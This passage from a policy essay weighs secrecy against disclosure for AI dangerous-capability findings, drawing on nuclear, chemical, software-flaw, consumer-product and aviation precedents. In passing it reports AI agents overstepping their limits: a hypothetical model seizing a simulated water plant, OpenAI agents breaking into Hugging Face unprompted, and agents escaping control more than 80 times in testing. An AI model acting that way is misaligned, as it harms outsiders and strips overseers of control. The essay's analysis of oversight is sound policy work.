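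The political scientist Robert Dahl was already worried about nuclear secrecy in 1953, when he wrote in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. He developed the point in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, where he asked whether public affairs have become so complex that they call for "guardians", an elite who know what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and can be relied on to pursue it. Nuclear weapons were his main example of a field in which citizens had in effect handed their decisions to such people.

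If the facts are classified, citizens can't learn enough to judge a policy, and their ignorance then becomes a reason to keep excluding them. Kennette Benedict, whose summary of Dahl appears in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, adds that leaving such decisions to officials conflicts with the principle of equality. Dahl also doubted that technical experts have special competence in the moral part of a decision. M's testers can estimate how often it would take over a plant, but they are no better qualified than anyone else to say how much of that risk a town should bear.

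Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* only partly supports the defence that nuclear weapons leave no alternative to secrecy. It separates the limits that come from the weapons from those that come from assumptions about strategy. Secrecy is avoidable under some of these assumptions, though van Buuren concludes that none of them makes nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* goes further and argues that secrecy has stifled debate about the weapons while doing little to stop their spread.

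### Civilian reactors

Reactors resemble consumer AI more than warheads do, because private utilities sell the electricity and people who live nearby face much of the risk whether or not they buy any.

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). Congress oversaw it through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. This gave the committee a stronger right to information than Executive Order 14409 gives anyone in Congress over AI tests.

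In 1957, while Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, the commission published WASH-740, a study in which Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Wellock (2021) calls the request "a major mistake" in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, because reactors had grown larger and the new estimates were far worse. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives both sets of estimates.

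| Worst-case estimate | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| When the public saw it | 1957 | 1973 |

Besides embarrassment, the commission had another problem with the update. Nobody could say how likely the worst case was, and without that it meant little. A contractor estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method's most pessimistic estimate was one in 100 million a year. The two estimates differed by a factor of 200,000, and the regulatory staff considered them useless.

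The commission could have published the update and said exactly that, but it withheld the results and refused requests from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. Wellock, the historian of the agency that now regulates reactors, says the update was unreleased but "not secret". In Pozen's terms it was a shallow secret, because people knew enough to ask for it. The lawyer Myron Cherry eventually threatened to sue, and the commission decided it had no choice but to release the update. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls the delay an eight-year cover-up and credits a FOIA request by the Union of Concerned Scientists for the release.

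The delay distorted at least one public argument. Walker recounts that in 1969 the writers Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan warned that a single accident might kill "tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of Americans". Their warning must have sounded far-fetched to anyone who had read the 1957 study. Readers could not have known that the government's unpublished worst case was 45,000 deaths.

The effect on trust is harder to establish. Public support for nuclear power eroded through the 1970s, but Wellock does not blame the delay. The commission had also lost a major court case on environmental review, and opponents accused it of stifling a member of its own staff at hearings on emergency cooling. Time magazine wrote that WASH-740, which the commission did publish, had "probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power plants than any other argument". An official in 1965 could reasonably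 have concluded that publishing another such study would turn more people against reactors.

The commission's next step is a better argument for openness. It hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the odds of an accident, partly hoping the new study would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, joked about the plan, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The draft appeared in 1974 and put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000. The commission had expected about one in a million. The draft also found that much of the danger came from small leaks and human error rather than spectacular failures.

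Critics harshly criticized the published study's calculations, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island later that year confirmed its warnings about small failures. Both the study's mistakes and its warnings were public by then, and the regulator used the study's insights in new rules.

### Chemical plants

The rules for American chemical plants are a more deliberate compromise between disclosure and secrecy. Under the Clean Air Act, a facility that handles large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes an estimate of how an accidental release would affect people living nearby. The first plans were due in June 1999, and FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* describes the fear that publishing some of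 this information would help terrorists choose targets.

Congress responded that August with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The next year, a rule from the EPA and Department of Justice gave officials and the public separate routes to the worst-case estimates. The public can read them at 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country, according to a 2025 EPA filing. Readers can't photocopy the documents or take them away, as PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* notes, and each can look up only 10 facilities a month, apart from those near their home or workplace. The law also required plants to hold a public meeting by February 2000, so neighbours could hear about the risk without visiting a reading room.

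Limiting each person to 10 plants a month hinders terrorists more than residents. A family living beside a plant wants to know about that plant, but a terrorist would want to compare many plants and pick the deadliest. One person would need more than eight years to look up 1,000 plants. A team of ten could do it in ten months, so the limit slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

The system has lasted, and in late 2025 the EPA was seeking to renew the paperwork behind it, with no new costs expected. It is unclear whether it has worked, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen, and a resident who can't spare a day to travel to a federal building may be no better informed than if the data were secret.

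Reading rooms would protect AI findings less well than chemical ones. The chemical rule relies on there being many plants, each dangerous to a different place, but there are only a few frontier models at a time, and an attacker would need to read about only one. Plants also stay in place for decades, while M might be obsolete before a water company could book a visit. The public meeting is a more useful feature to copy, because it obliged the company to present the conclusion to the people at risk.

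### Flaws in commercial software

Secrecy about software flaws is the closest precedent for secrecy about AI, because it also concerns products that ordinary people use. When a US agency discovers a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying and hacking. If it keeps the flaw secret, everyone who uses the software remains exposed to anyone else who finds it.

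Since 2010, the U.S. government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose or withhold software flaws. "Equities" here means the competing interests of its agencies. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say whether disclosing or withholding the flaw would affect their work. If they disagree, a board votes. The agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw if the board votes to do so; otherwise, the board reviews the flaw again every year.

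The 2017 version of the rules tells the board to favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* announced the criteria, which fall into four groups:

- **Defence.** How widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, and whether the maker could fix it.
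- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** How useful the flaw is to the government.
- **Commerce.** What would happen to relations with companies if they learned that the government had known.
- **International partnerships.** What it would do to relations with allies.

On paper, this is close to Thompson's second-order publicity, because the public can see and criticise the criteria without learning about any particular flaw. But the process itself was classified until 2014, and Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that in its early years only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the rules required. Outsiders couldn't complain about this because they didn't know the process existed.

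Publishing the rules has not made the results easy to check. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had decided to keep secret in an earlier year. The page does not say how many flaws the government withheld, and the number that makers went on to patch "is unknown". The government has previously claimed that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. If that was true in 2023, it withheld about four at most, but nobody without clearance can confirm this.

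Some flaws never reach the board because agencies can skip the review if they bought a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. Critics object that only government agencies vote, so nobody represents the people who use the software. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can apply its own criteria, since even Microsoft struggles to find out where its code has ended up. The intelligence committees receive a fuller, classified report, but the office of Senator Ron Wyden, who published the one-page version, says it still isn't enough for proper oversight.

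AI has brought the process for handling software flaws into the debate about risk findings. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that this process has to change because AI is about to find far more flaws than the process was built to handle. The Treasury helps manage GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for such flaws, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to patch first.

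The NSA's position is more awkward. It runs the secretariat for the flaw process, and its director decides which AI models the government's review covers. It also reportedly uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos for offensive operations (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Suppose the agency tests M and finds that the model can break into a popular brand of water-plant software that a rival country also uses. The finding would warn American water companies of a danger, but the agency could also use it to attack foreign ones. The agency may have good reasons for staying silent, but a water company would not decide on the same grounds.

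Officials can also disclose risk findings when it suits them. In June 2026 the NSA's chief said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). Few risk findings are more alarming, yet no disaster followed the announcement. He did not name the flaws, so he disclosed the conclusion without the method behind it.

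### The six points together

| | Nuclear weapons | Reactors | Chemical plants | Software flaws | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the risk | Everyone, and weapons workers in particular | Workers and neighbours | Workers and neighbours | Users, and anyone who relies on them | Users, and strangers such as the town downstream |
| Who chose it | Governments | Utilities and regulators | Plant owners and regulators | Users chose the software but not the flaw | Developers; users in part |
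| Who owns the technology | The state | Mostly private utilities | Private companies | Private companies | Private companies |
| Can outsiders test it? | No | No, but they can estimate the damage | No, but they can estimate the damage | Yes | Yes after release, usually with safeguards on |
| What secrecy protects | Designs and war plans; sometimes officials | Mainly the case for nuclear power | Plants, from attackers | The government's ability to hack | Attack methods, companies' business and possibly the government's ability to hack |
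| Who checks the secret-keeper | Congress | One committee; later the courts and a separate regulator | The EPA, local officials and people who visit | A board of agencies, with reports to Congress | Varies: state and EU regulators, some outside testers, and Congress if it asks |

AI differs from the other technologies in having so many of the features in the table together. Each feature is also found in at least one of the others. Reactors and chemical plants also put strangers at risk for a private company's profit, and software flaws also affect people who bought an ordinary product.

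AI looks better than most of the others on only one point, outside testing, because anyone with an account can try M. Some models can be inspected even more closely. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, which anyone can download, to find new software flaws. Developers also sometimes publish bad news about their own models. In September 2026, according to the security policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its own safety framework. It was the first model to reach that level, and it had found two zero-days by itself during testing.

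### The argument that AI is not special

Weapons secrecy has already done most of what people fear from AI secrecy, and to people who had even less choice, which is the best reason to doubt that AI secrecy is worse. A Senate committee's staff reported in 1989 that the government learned in the late 1940s that radiation from its bomb factories posed serious health risks, but decided not to tell the workers. More than 600,000 people had worked in the weapons plants by 1989, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). In 1947 an official wrote that experiments in which materials were "intentionally introduced into the human system" needed to stay secret, according to the notes to the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*.

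Someone who dislikes M can close their account, but nobody could opt out of the risk from the hydrogen bomb, which threatened people in countries that had no vote on it. If secrecy is wrong because it exposes people to a hidden risk without their consent, then nuclear secrecy was worse than anything that has happened with AI.

This is right about consent, and it means that AI has not raised a wholly new problem. But the fact that nuclear secrecy was bad is a poor reason to repeat it. The bomb workers needed to know how much radiation they were getting, not how the bomb worked. A warning posted on a factory wall would probably have given the Soviet Union nothing useful that it couldn't have got in other ways. Even where secrecy was most defensible, officials hid a hazard that they could have disclosed without revealing the design.

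That separation is harder for AI, because the conclusion about M may be enough to guide an attacker. A worst-case chemical estimate can also help attackers choose targets, because it shows where an accident would kill the most people. News that a product contains a serious flaw can help them too. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a growing tension between attack and defence as AI in both the United States and China gets better at finding flaws.

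AI is therefore better compared with chemical plants and software flaws than with warheads. In those two fields, the law has at least tried to warn people at risk without giving everyone a list of targets. There is a strong case for hiding bomb designs, but it doesn't carry over to test thresholds or lists of trusted partners, as supporters of secrecy imply when they compare AI with warheads. Some AI findings are also more dangerous than ordinary consumer information, which supporters of publication obscure when they contrast those findings with warhead designs.

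The claim that AI is worse still has some merit. People living near a reactor could do little with an accident estimate except protest or move, whereas a water company that learned about M could disconnect a vulnerable system the same day. AI systems also change so quickly that an eight-year delay like the one over WASH-740 would outlast several generations of models, and the public would have nothing left to decide when it ended.

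### What would settle it

These arguments are about how much harm secrecy does and how much protection it gives, and both can be partly measured. One useful measure is the "collision rate", security researchers' term for the likelihood that someone else will find the same flaw in the same period. If it is high, keeping a flaw secret does not protect people for long.

The same measure would work for AI. Suppose a regulator held 50 withheld findings about models on sale, and outsiders reproduced 40 of them within a month of release. Secrecy would then have protected most of the findings for only a few weeks, while keeping ordinary users ignorant of things that skilled attackers could discover themselves. If outsiders reproduced only two in a year, the case for treating findings like weapon designs would be much stronger. The rate could easily differ between hacking, where anyone can try a model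 against a copy of the software, and biology, where checking a result takes a laboratory.

A regulator could also find out what people would have done differently by opening a sample of withheld findings after a year and showing them to the water companies, legislators and users concerned. If hardly any would have acted on the findings, AI secrecy would resemble the reactor case, where secrecy mainly damaged public debate, but it would be worse if many would have disconnected an AI product or voted differently. People exaggerate their foresight once they know how things turned out, so it would be better to ask them before saying whether anything went wrong.

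There is slight evidence of how often decisions to withhold software flaws were mistaken. In 2023 the board released 10 flaws that it had previously withheld, although it may have done so because circumstances changed. The US government publishes no equivalent figure for AI findings. Congress could require one by extending the law that requires the one-page report on flaws, but the new report would also need to give the number of findings still withheld, which the report on flaws omits.

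## What product safety law makes public about known hazards

Companies that sell household goods in the United States must tell a federal agency when they learn that a product may seriously hurt someone. If that duty covered frontier models, the developer of Model M might have to report that M took over a simulated water plant in 3 of 20 attempts. The public might still not find out, because the same law restricts what the agency can disclose.

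### The duty to report and the limits on publication

In the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), Congress found that products were often too complex for people to anticipate the risks and protect themselves. The Act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to help protect them.

Section 15(b) requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the CPSC when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". They have 24 hours to report, but can take up to 10 working days to investigate if they are unsure. The CPSC advises companies to report "when in doubt", and companies that fail to report may face civil or criminal penalties.

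A laboratory result can be enough to require a report, even if nobody has been hurt. But a company that never ran the water-plant test would have no result to report. The CPSC can hold a company responsible for what a reasonable investigation would have revealed, but it would have trouble proving what the test would have found.

Section 6(b) then limits what the CPSC can tell everyone else. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's staff report *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) describes the limits. The CPSC can't disclose a company's report unless it sues the company, accepts the company's plan for fixing the problem, gets the company's permission, or publishes a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure. Before it releases anything else that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the manufacturer 15 days to comment and make sure the information is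 accurate and "fair in the circumstances". A manufacturer that still objects can ask a court to stop the release.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a false alarm from a government agency can ruin a good product, and companies might report fewer doubtful cases if every report made the news. But other American safety agencies manage without a rule like section 6(b). David Friedman, a former head of the car safety agency, told Consumer Reports that the rule was "a dangerous anomaly". His agency could call for a recall of millions of deadly Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

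The public can also consult a complaints database, SaferProducts.gov, which the CPSC opened in 2011 under section 6A of the Act. Consumers, doctors and others can report harm from a product. The CPSC normally publishes each report 10 business days after sending it to the manufacturer, and includes the manufacturer's comments if the manufacturer requests it. These complaints are exempt from section 6(b), but companies' own section 15(b) reports are not, and they stay out of the database.

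A similar database for AI would work for incidents that outsiders notice. For example, Hugging Face could have filed a report when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The database would do little to make dangerous-capability findings public, because only the testers know about results such as M's three successes.

### The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price, owned by the toy company Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. The sleeper held a baby at a 30-degree incline, and Fisher-Price marketed it for overnight use, although paediatricians had long advised parents to put babies to sleep flat. Fisher-Price sold 4.7 million of the sleepers.

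According to the House committee's staff, Fisher-Price's own safety committee asked three times in 2008 and 2009 for research on how the sleeper positioned babies. The company launched the sleeper without any study showing that sleeping at an angle was safe. Regulators in Australia and Canada objected to it in 2010 and 2011.

| Date | Deaths known to Fisher-Price or the CPSC | What they told the public |
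|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Fisher-Price received a report of a 15-week-old who had died in September 2011 | Nothing |
| February 2018 | Fisher-Price acknowledged 14 deaths to the CPSC, whose staff had counted 17 | Nothing |
| May 31, 2018 | At least 17 | Babies had died in inclined sleepers; the alert named no brand |
| April 5, 2019 | About 32, by Fisher-Price's count | Ten babies had died in the Rock 'n Play since 2015 after rolling over |
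| April 12, 2019 | More than 30 | More than 30 babies had died, and Fisher-Price was recalling the sleeper |
| January 2023 | About 100, at least 8 of them after the recall | The same |

In February 2018, a senior CPSC official saw the agency's count of 17 deaths and wrote to a colleague, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this." The CPSC first named the product in a public warning nearly 14 months after the count.

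Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Sleeper Should Be Recalled* describes a couple whose five-month-old son died in the sleeper in December 2017. They then found that worried parents and paediatricians had already posted warnings online, and they added their own on Amazon. But a bereaved family knew mainly about its own case, while the company and the CPSC could see how many cases there were.

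The total came out by accident. In early 2019 Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, asked the CPSC for data on deaths and injuries, and the CPSC forgot to remove the names of manufacturers and products before sending it. Consumer Reports refused the CPSC's request to destroy the data. An official also asked the organisation not to publish its story, according to its *CR statement regarding CPSC information disclosure*.

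Consumer Reports found at least 29 deaths in the data and asked the CPSC for comment on April 1, 2019. The same day, the CPSC told Fisher-Price it was about to issue an alert and gave the company 24 hours to comment instead of the usual 15 days. Fisher-Price offered a recall three days later. At first it wanted only to stop sales and send existing owners a new warning label.

The committee's staff concluded that the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021 if the CPSC had not made its mistake. This is plausible but hard to prove. Robert Kaye, who ran compliance at the CPSC, told the staff that the agency had also received reports of more deaths and early results from a study suggesting that inclined sleepers were unsafe. The 24-hour notice also shows that the CPSC could move quickly when it considered the danger urgent. Part of the delay came from its doubts about the evidence, which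 was limited because nobody had done the research. The study cost the CPSC $248,000, while the sleeper had brought Fisher-Price at least $200 million in revenue.

Consumer Reports found that a one-month-old girl in Tennessee and a nine-day-old boy in Texas died in Rock 'n Plays in spring 2018, after the CPSC had counted 17 deaths. Their parents might have missed or ignored a warning, and a death in a sleeper does not prove that the sleeper caused it. Fisher-Price blamed illness and misuse for many of the deaths. It also hired consultants who calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. The CPSC thought the consultants had badly undercounted cribs, which families hand down and sell second-hand.

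That dispute is a good argument for publishing a company's reply alongside the number of deaths, since the number alone can mislead. But outside statisticians could have spotted the problem with the cribs in 2018 if they had seen the analysis.

In CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount*, published after the recall, a commissioner called section 6(b) the "Gag Rule" and complained that it still prevented the agency from saying how many of the sleepers remained in people's homes. The death toll in the table's last row comes from CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers*, in which the company cautioned that it could not confirm the circumstances of some deaths, or even the product involved.

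The Rock 'n Play case is strong evidence against letting a company's commercial interests delay a warning. It is weaker evidence against secrecy for security reasons, because nobody could have used the number of deaths to hurt a baby. The case would be a close parallel to M if M's developer hid its result to protect sales, but a poor one if the developer hid it because the software's maker had not yet fixed the flaw.

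### Chemical and pesticide studies

American chemical law, by contrast, presumes disclosure. Under section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company generally can't keep a health and safety study secret once the chemical is on the market, though it can protect details that would reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The same rule would make M's score and the design of the test public once M went on sale. Keeping the attack commands secret would require a separate exception, because the one for chemicals was written to protect recipes from competitors rather than to keep information from attackers.

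Section 8(e) of the Act also requires a company that learns of a substantial risk from a chemical to tell the EPA immediately, and the EPA normally posts these notices online. But the law can deny secrecy to a study without ensuring that anyone publishes it. The EPA stopped posting the notices regularly in 2019, citing a lack of resources, and resumed only in 2022.

The European Union reached a similar position through a dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority had relied on unpublished company studies of whether glyphosate was toxic or caused cancer, and it refused to give parts of them to a researcher, Anthony Tweedale, and to four members of the European Parliament. On March 7, 2019, the EU's General Court annulled both refusals.

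EU law presumes that the public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment outweighs a company's commercial interests. EFSA argued that the studies concerned glyphosate's hazards rather than its emissions. The court disagreed because a pesticide is released into the environment in normal use, and people are entitled to understand how it could affect them as well as how much of it is there.

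The ruling doesn't extend to AI, because a chatbot emits nothing in this sense. The court's reasoning is still relevant to non-users, because anyone had the right to see the studies, including people who had never bought weedkiller. A resident of the town downstream could make the same kind of claim about M, but would need a new law to support it.

The EU then changed the procedure through a transparency regulation it adopted in 2019. Since March 2021, EFSA has published the studies behind an application early in its review, except for confidential details that the company can justify withholding. Companies must also notify EFSA of each relevant study when they commission it. If they leave a notified study out of the application without a good reason, EFSA can't treat the application as valid.

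That second duty is close to the register of dangerous-capability tests that Pozen's argument supports. Under such a register, M's developer would have to register the water-plant test before it knew the result, so it could not quietly drop the test after a bad score. The rule works for pesticides because a company needs approval before it can sell one. If the review of AI models is voluntary, regulators have no comparable approval to withhold.

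### The Boeing 737 MAX records

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that flight software called MCAS would switch on only during an unusual manoeuvre. A Boeing employee realised that it also switched on at ordinary speeds, but the company did not correct its account, and pilots' manuals contained no information about MCAS.

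While the FAA was deciding whether to let the plane fly again, the passengers' group Flyers Rights asked for the documents behind the decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them as confidential commercial information, which FOIA exempts from disclosure. Flyers Rights had good reason to check the FAA's work, since Boeing had misled the agency when it first approved the plane. Six aviation safety experts supported the group in court.

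A federal appeals court sided with the FAA in June 2023. Judge Tatel (2023), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected each of the group's arguments:

- **Promises of openness.** The head of the FAA had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". These statements were too general to commit anyone to releasing particular documents.
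- **The FAA's own comments.** The agency could withhold comments that its staff had written, because they would have revealed what Boeing had told it.
- **Secret law.** Agencies may not regulate by secret rules, but Boeing's methods of showing that its plane was safe applied only to that plane and bound nobody else.
- **Partial release.** The FAA had explained in enough detail why it couldn't separate more of the text. Even a table of contents could give competitors a "roadmap" to Boeing's methods.

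The ruling depended on what kind of information the documents contained, not on how dangerous the product was. The same reasoning would probably let an agency withhold M's test report and any staff comments that repeated its contents.

The case for disclosure might be stronger for two kinds of AI record. When government testers run M themselves, the score does not come from the developer. Tatel accepted that an agency can sometimes release its own analysis without exposing a company's data, although the government might still rely on another exemption. A threshold that officials apply to every developer looks more like a rule than Boeing's methods did. But Tatel noted that no court had yet used the ban on secret law to narrow the exemption for business information, and the ban might not help with a classified threshold in a voluntary scheme.

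### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for consumers to buy, use or enjoy. Free chatbots would meet the consumer-use requirement, but "article" normally suggests a physical thing. The Act would cover a talking toy that ran on M, and M might count as one of the toy's components, but it is doubtful that the Act covers M on a website.

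American courts have taken a similar view of liability for defective products, with some exceptions. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that product liability covers tangible things, not the ideas in a book. But it accepted that an aviation chart could be a product, because a pilot uses it like a compass, and suggested that software might be one too.

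A chatbot can resemble either the book or the compass. M acts much like a book when it describes how water-plant software works, but if it logs in and opens the valves, the result is much harder to call an idea. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where her complaint concerned its design. The state of Florida made a strict liability claim against OpenAI in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

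### Whether misuse counts as a defect

M's hacking ability harms people mainly when somebody uses it to attack them, and product law does not readily hold a manufacturer responsible for that. The CPSC's rules on what companies must report, *16 C.F.R. Part 1115*, give the example of a knife. Its sharp blade can injure someone, but the sharpness is not a defect because the knife needs it to cut. The CPSC also considers how foreseeable misuse is.

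M's developer could argue that hacking ability is like a knife's sharpness, since engineers need the same ability to find and fix flaws. A safeguard that fails against a common jailbreak is easier to call a defect, because it doesn't serve its only purpose. On this view, though, the developer might not have to report its most worrying result, which is that M took over the plant three times when it had no safeguards. M never did so with safeguards, so the version on sale would seem to have no defect, even if someone who stole M could remove them.

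The duty to report an "unreasonable risk" does not depend on a defect, so regulators could use it to get around this argument. But Congress excluded guns from the Act, and guns are the household product whose danger to strangers most obviously comes from the user. That exclusion offers little support for extending the Act to criminal misuse of a chatbot.

The law fits much better when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a customer whose agent did the same would have an ordinary complaint that the product malfunctioned. Product safety law may therefore apply to findings about agents disobeying instructions sooner than to findings about what a model can help a criminal do.

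### Who could use a warning

A parent who learned that the Rock 'n Play was dangerous could put the baby in a crib instead. Someone who uses M to write emails has no comparable way to act on the news that M can attack water plants, because cancelling their subscription would not make the plants any safer.

American courts often draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product unreasonably unsafe. The seller sometimes has to warn people other than buyers and users if it should know that they can reduce the danger, and water companies would fit that description well.

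The Restatement also describes a duty to warn after a sale, which depends partly on whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether they are likely to be unaware of the risk, and whether they could act on the warning. M's developer could easily write to the water companies and the software's maker. The duty would be harder to extend to voters, who can't directly protect themselves from M. So even a generous reading of the duty would often lead only to a private letter, which wouldn't inform the public debate.

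### Evidence from lawsuits

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath. Consumer Reports learned from one such case that Fisher-Price had not done an independent study before selling the sleeper. A family in Hidalgo County, Texas, had sued after their two-month-old daughter died in October 2013, and their lawyer questioned Mattel's head of product safety.

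Lawsuits are slow, and people can usually bring them only after someone has been hurt. Judges often order the parties to keep sensitive documents confidential, and companies can settle before a trial makes the evidence public. A finding that an AI product has a dangerous capability is most useful before anyone uses that capability in an attack, when there may be no victim to sue.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make evidence easier to get. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use online. It excludes free open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

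Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A developer can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. M's developer would struggle to show this because the water-plant result is in its files.

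Several limits make the directive less useful for findings like M's. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a resident who drank poisoned water could sue, but the water company couldn't recover its own losses. A company remains fully liable when a third party's act, such as exploiting a security flaw, contributes to the harm, but only if the company's product was defective. That helps a claim against the maker of the water-plant software more clearly than one against M's developer. The evidence also goes to the claimant and the court rather than the public. EU countries must publish final judgments from their higher courts, but these may come years after a model is obsolete.

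Liability could also discourage testing, because a claimant might later use any alarming result that a developer writes down. But testing less would be risky for developers too, since Fisher-Price's failure to do certain research became evidence against it.

Public warnings can be used in court too. In November 2026, four American advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, to stop what the groups consider unlawful risks to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. It quotes the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason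 to tell prospective shareholders about this risk. Its customers had no equivalent right to be told, although anyone could read the filing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT.

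California Attorney General Bonta avoided the question of whether an AI model is a product by relying on unfair competition law and public nuisance in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community at large, so the nuisance claim can cover people who have never used ChatGPT.

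California has used public nuisance law against a consumer hazard. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The case depended on proof that the companies had known about the danger. Risk findings could provide the same kind of proof in a case against an AI developer.

The suit has already made public Bonta's claim that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting the details, which is a bad sign for proxy oversight by officials with less power.

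OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

General promises matter more in this suit than they did in the Boeing case. Flyers Rights lost partly because vague statements about openness did not oblige anyone to release documents. Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's promises were misleading, not that they committed the company to publishing anything, and test results that contradicted the promises would help him do so. A developer could reduce that legal risk by publishing bad results or by making fewer promises about safety.

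### What would settle the question

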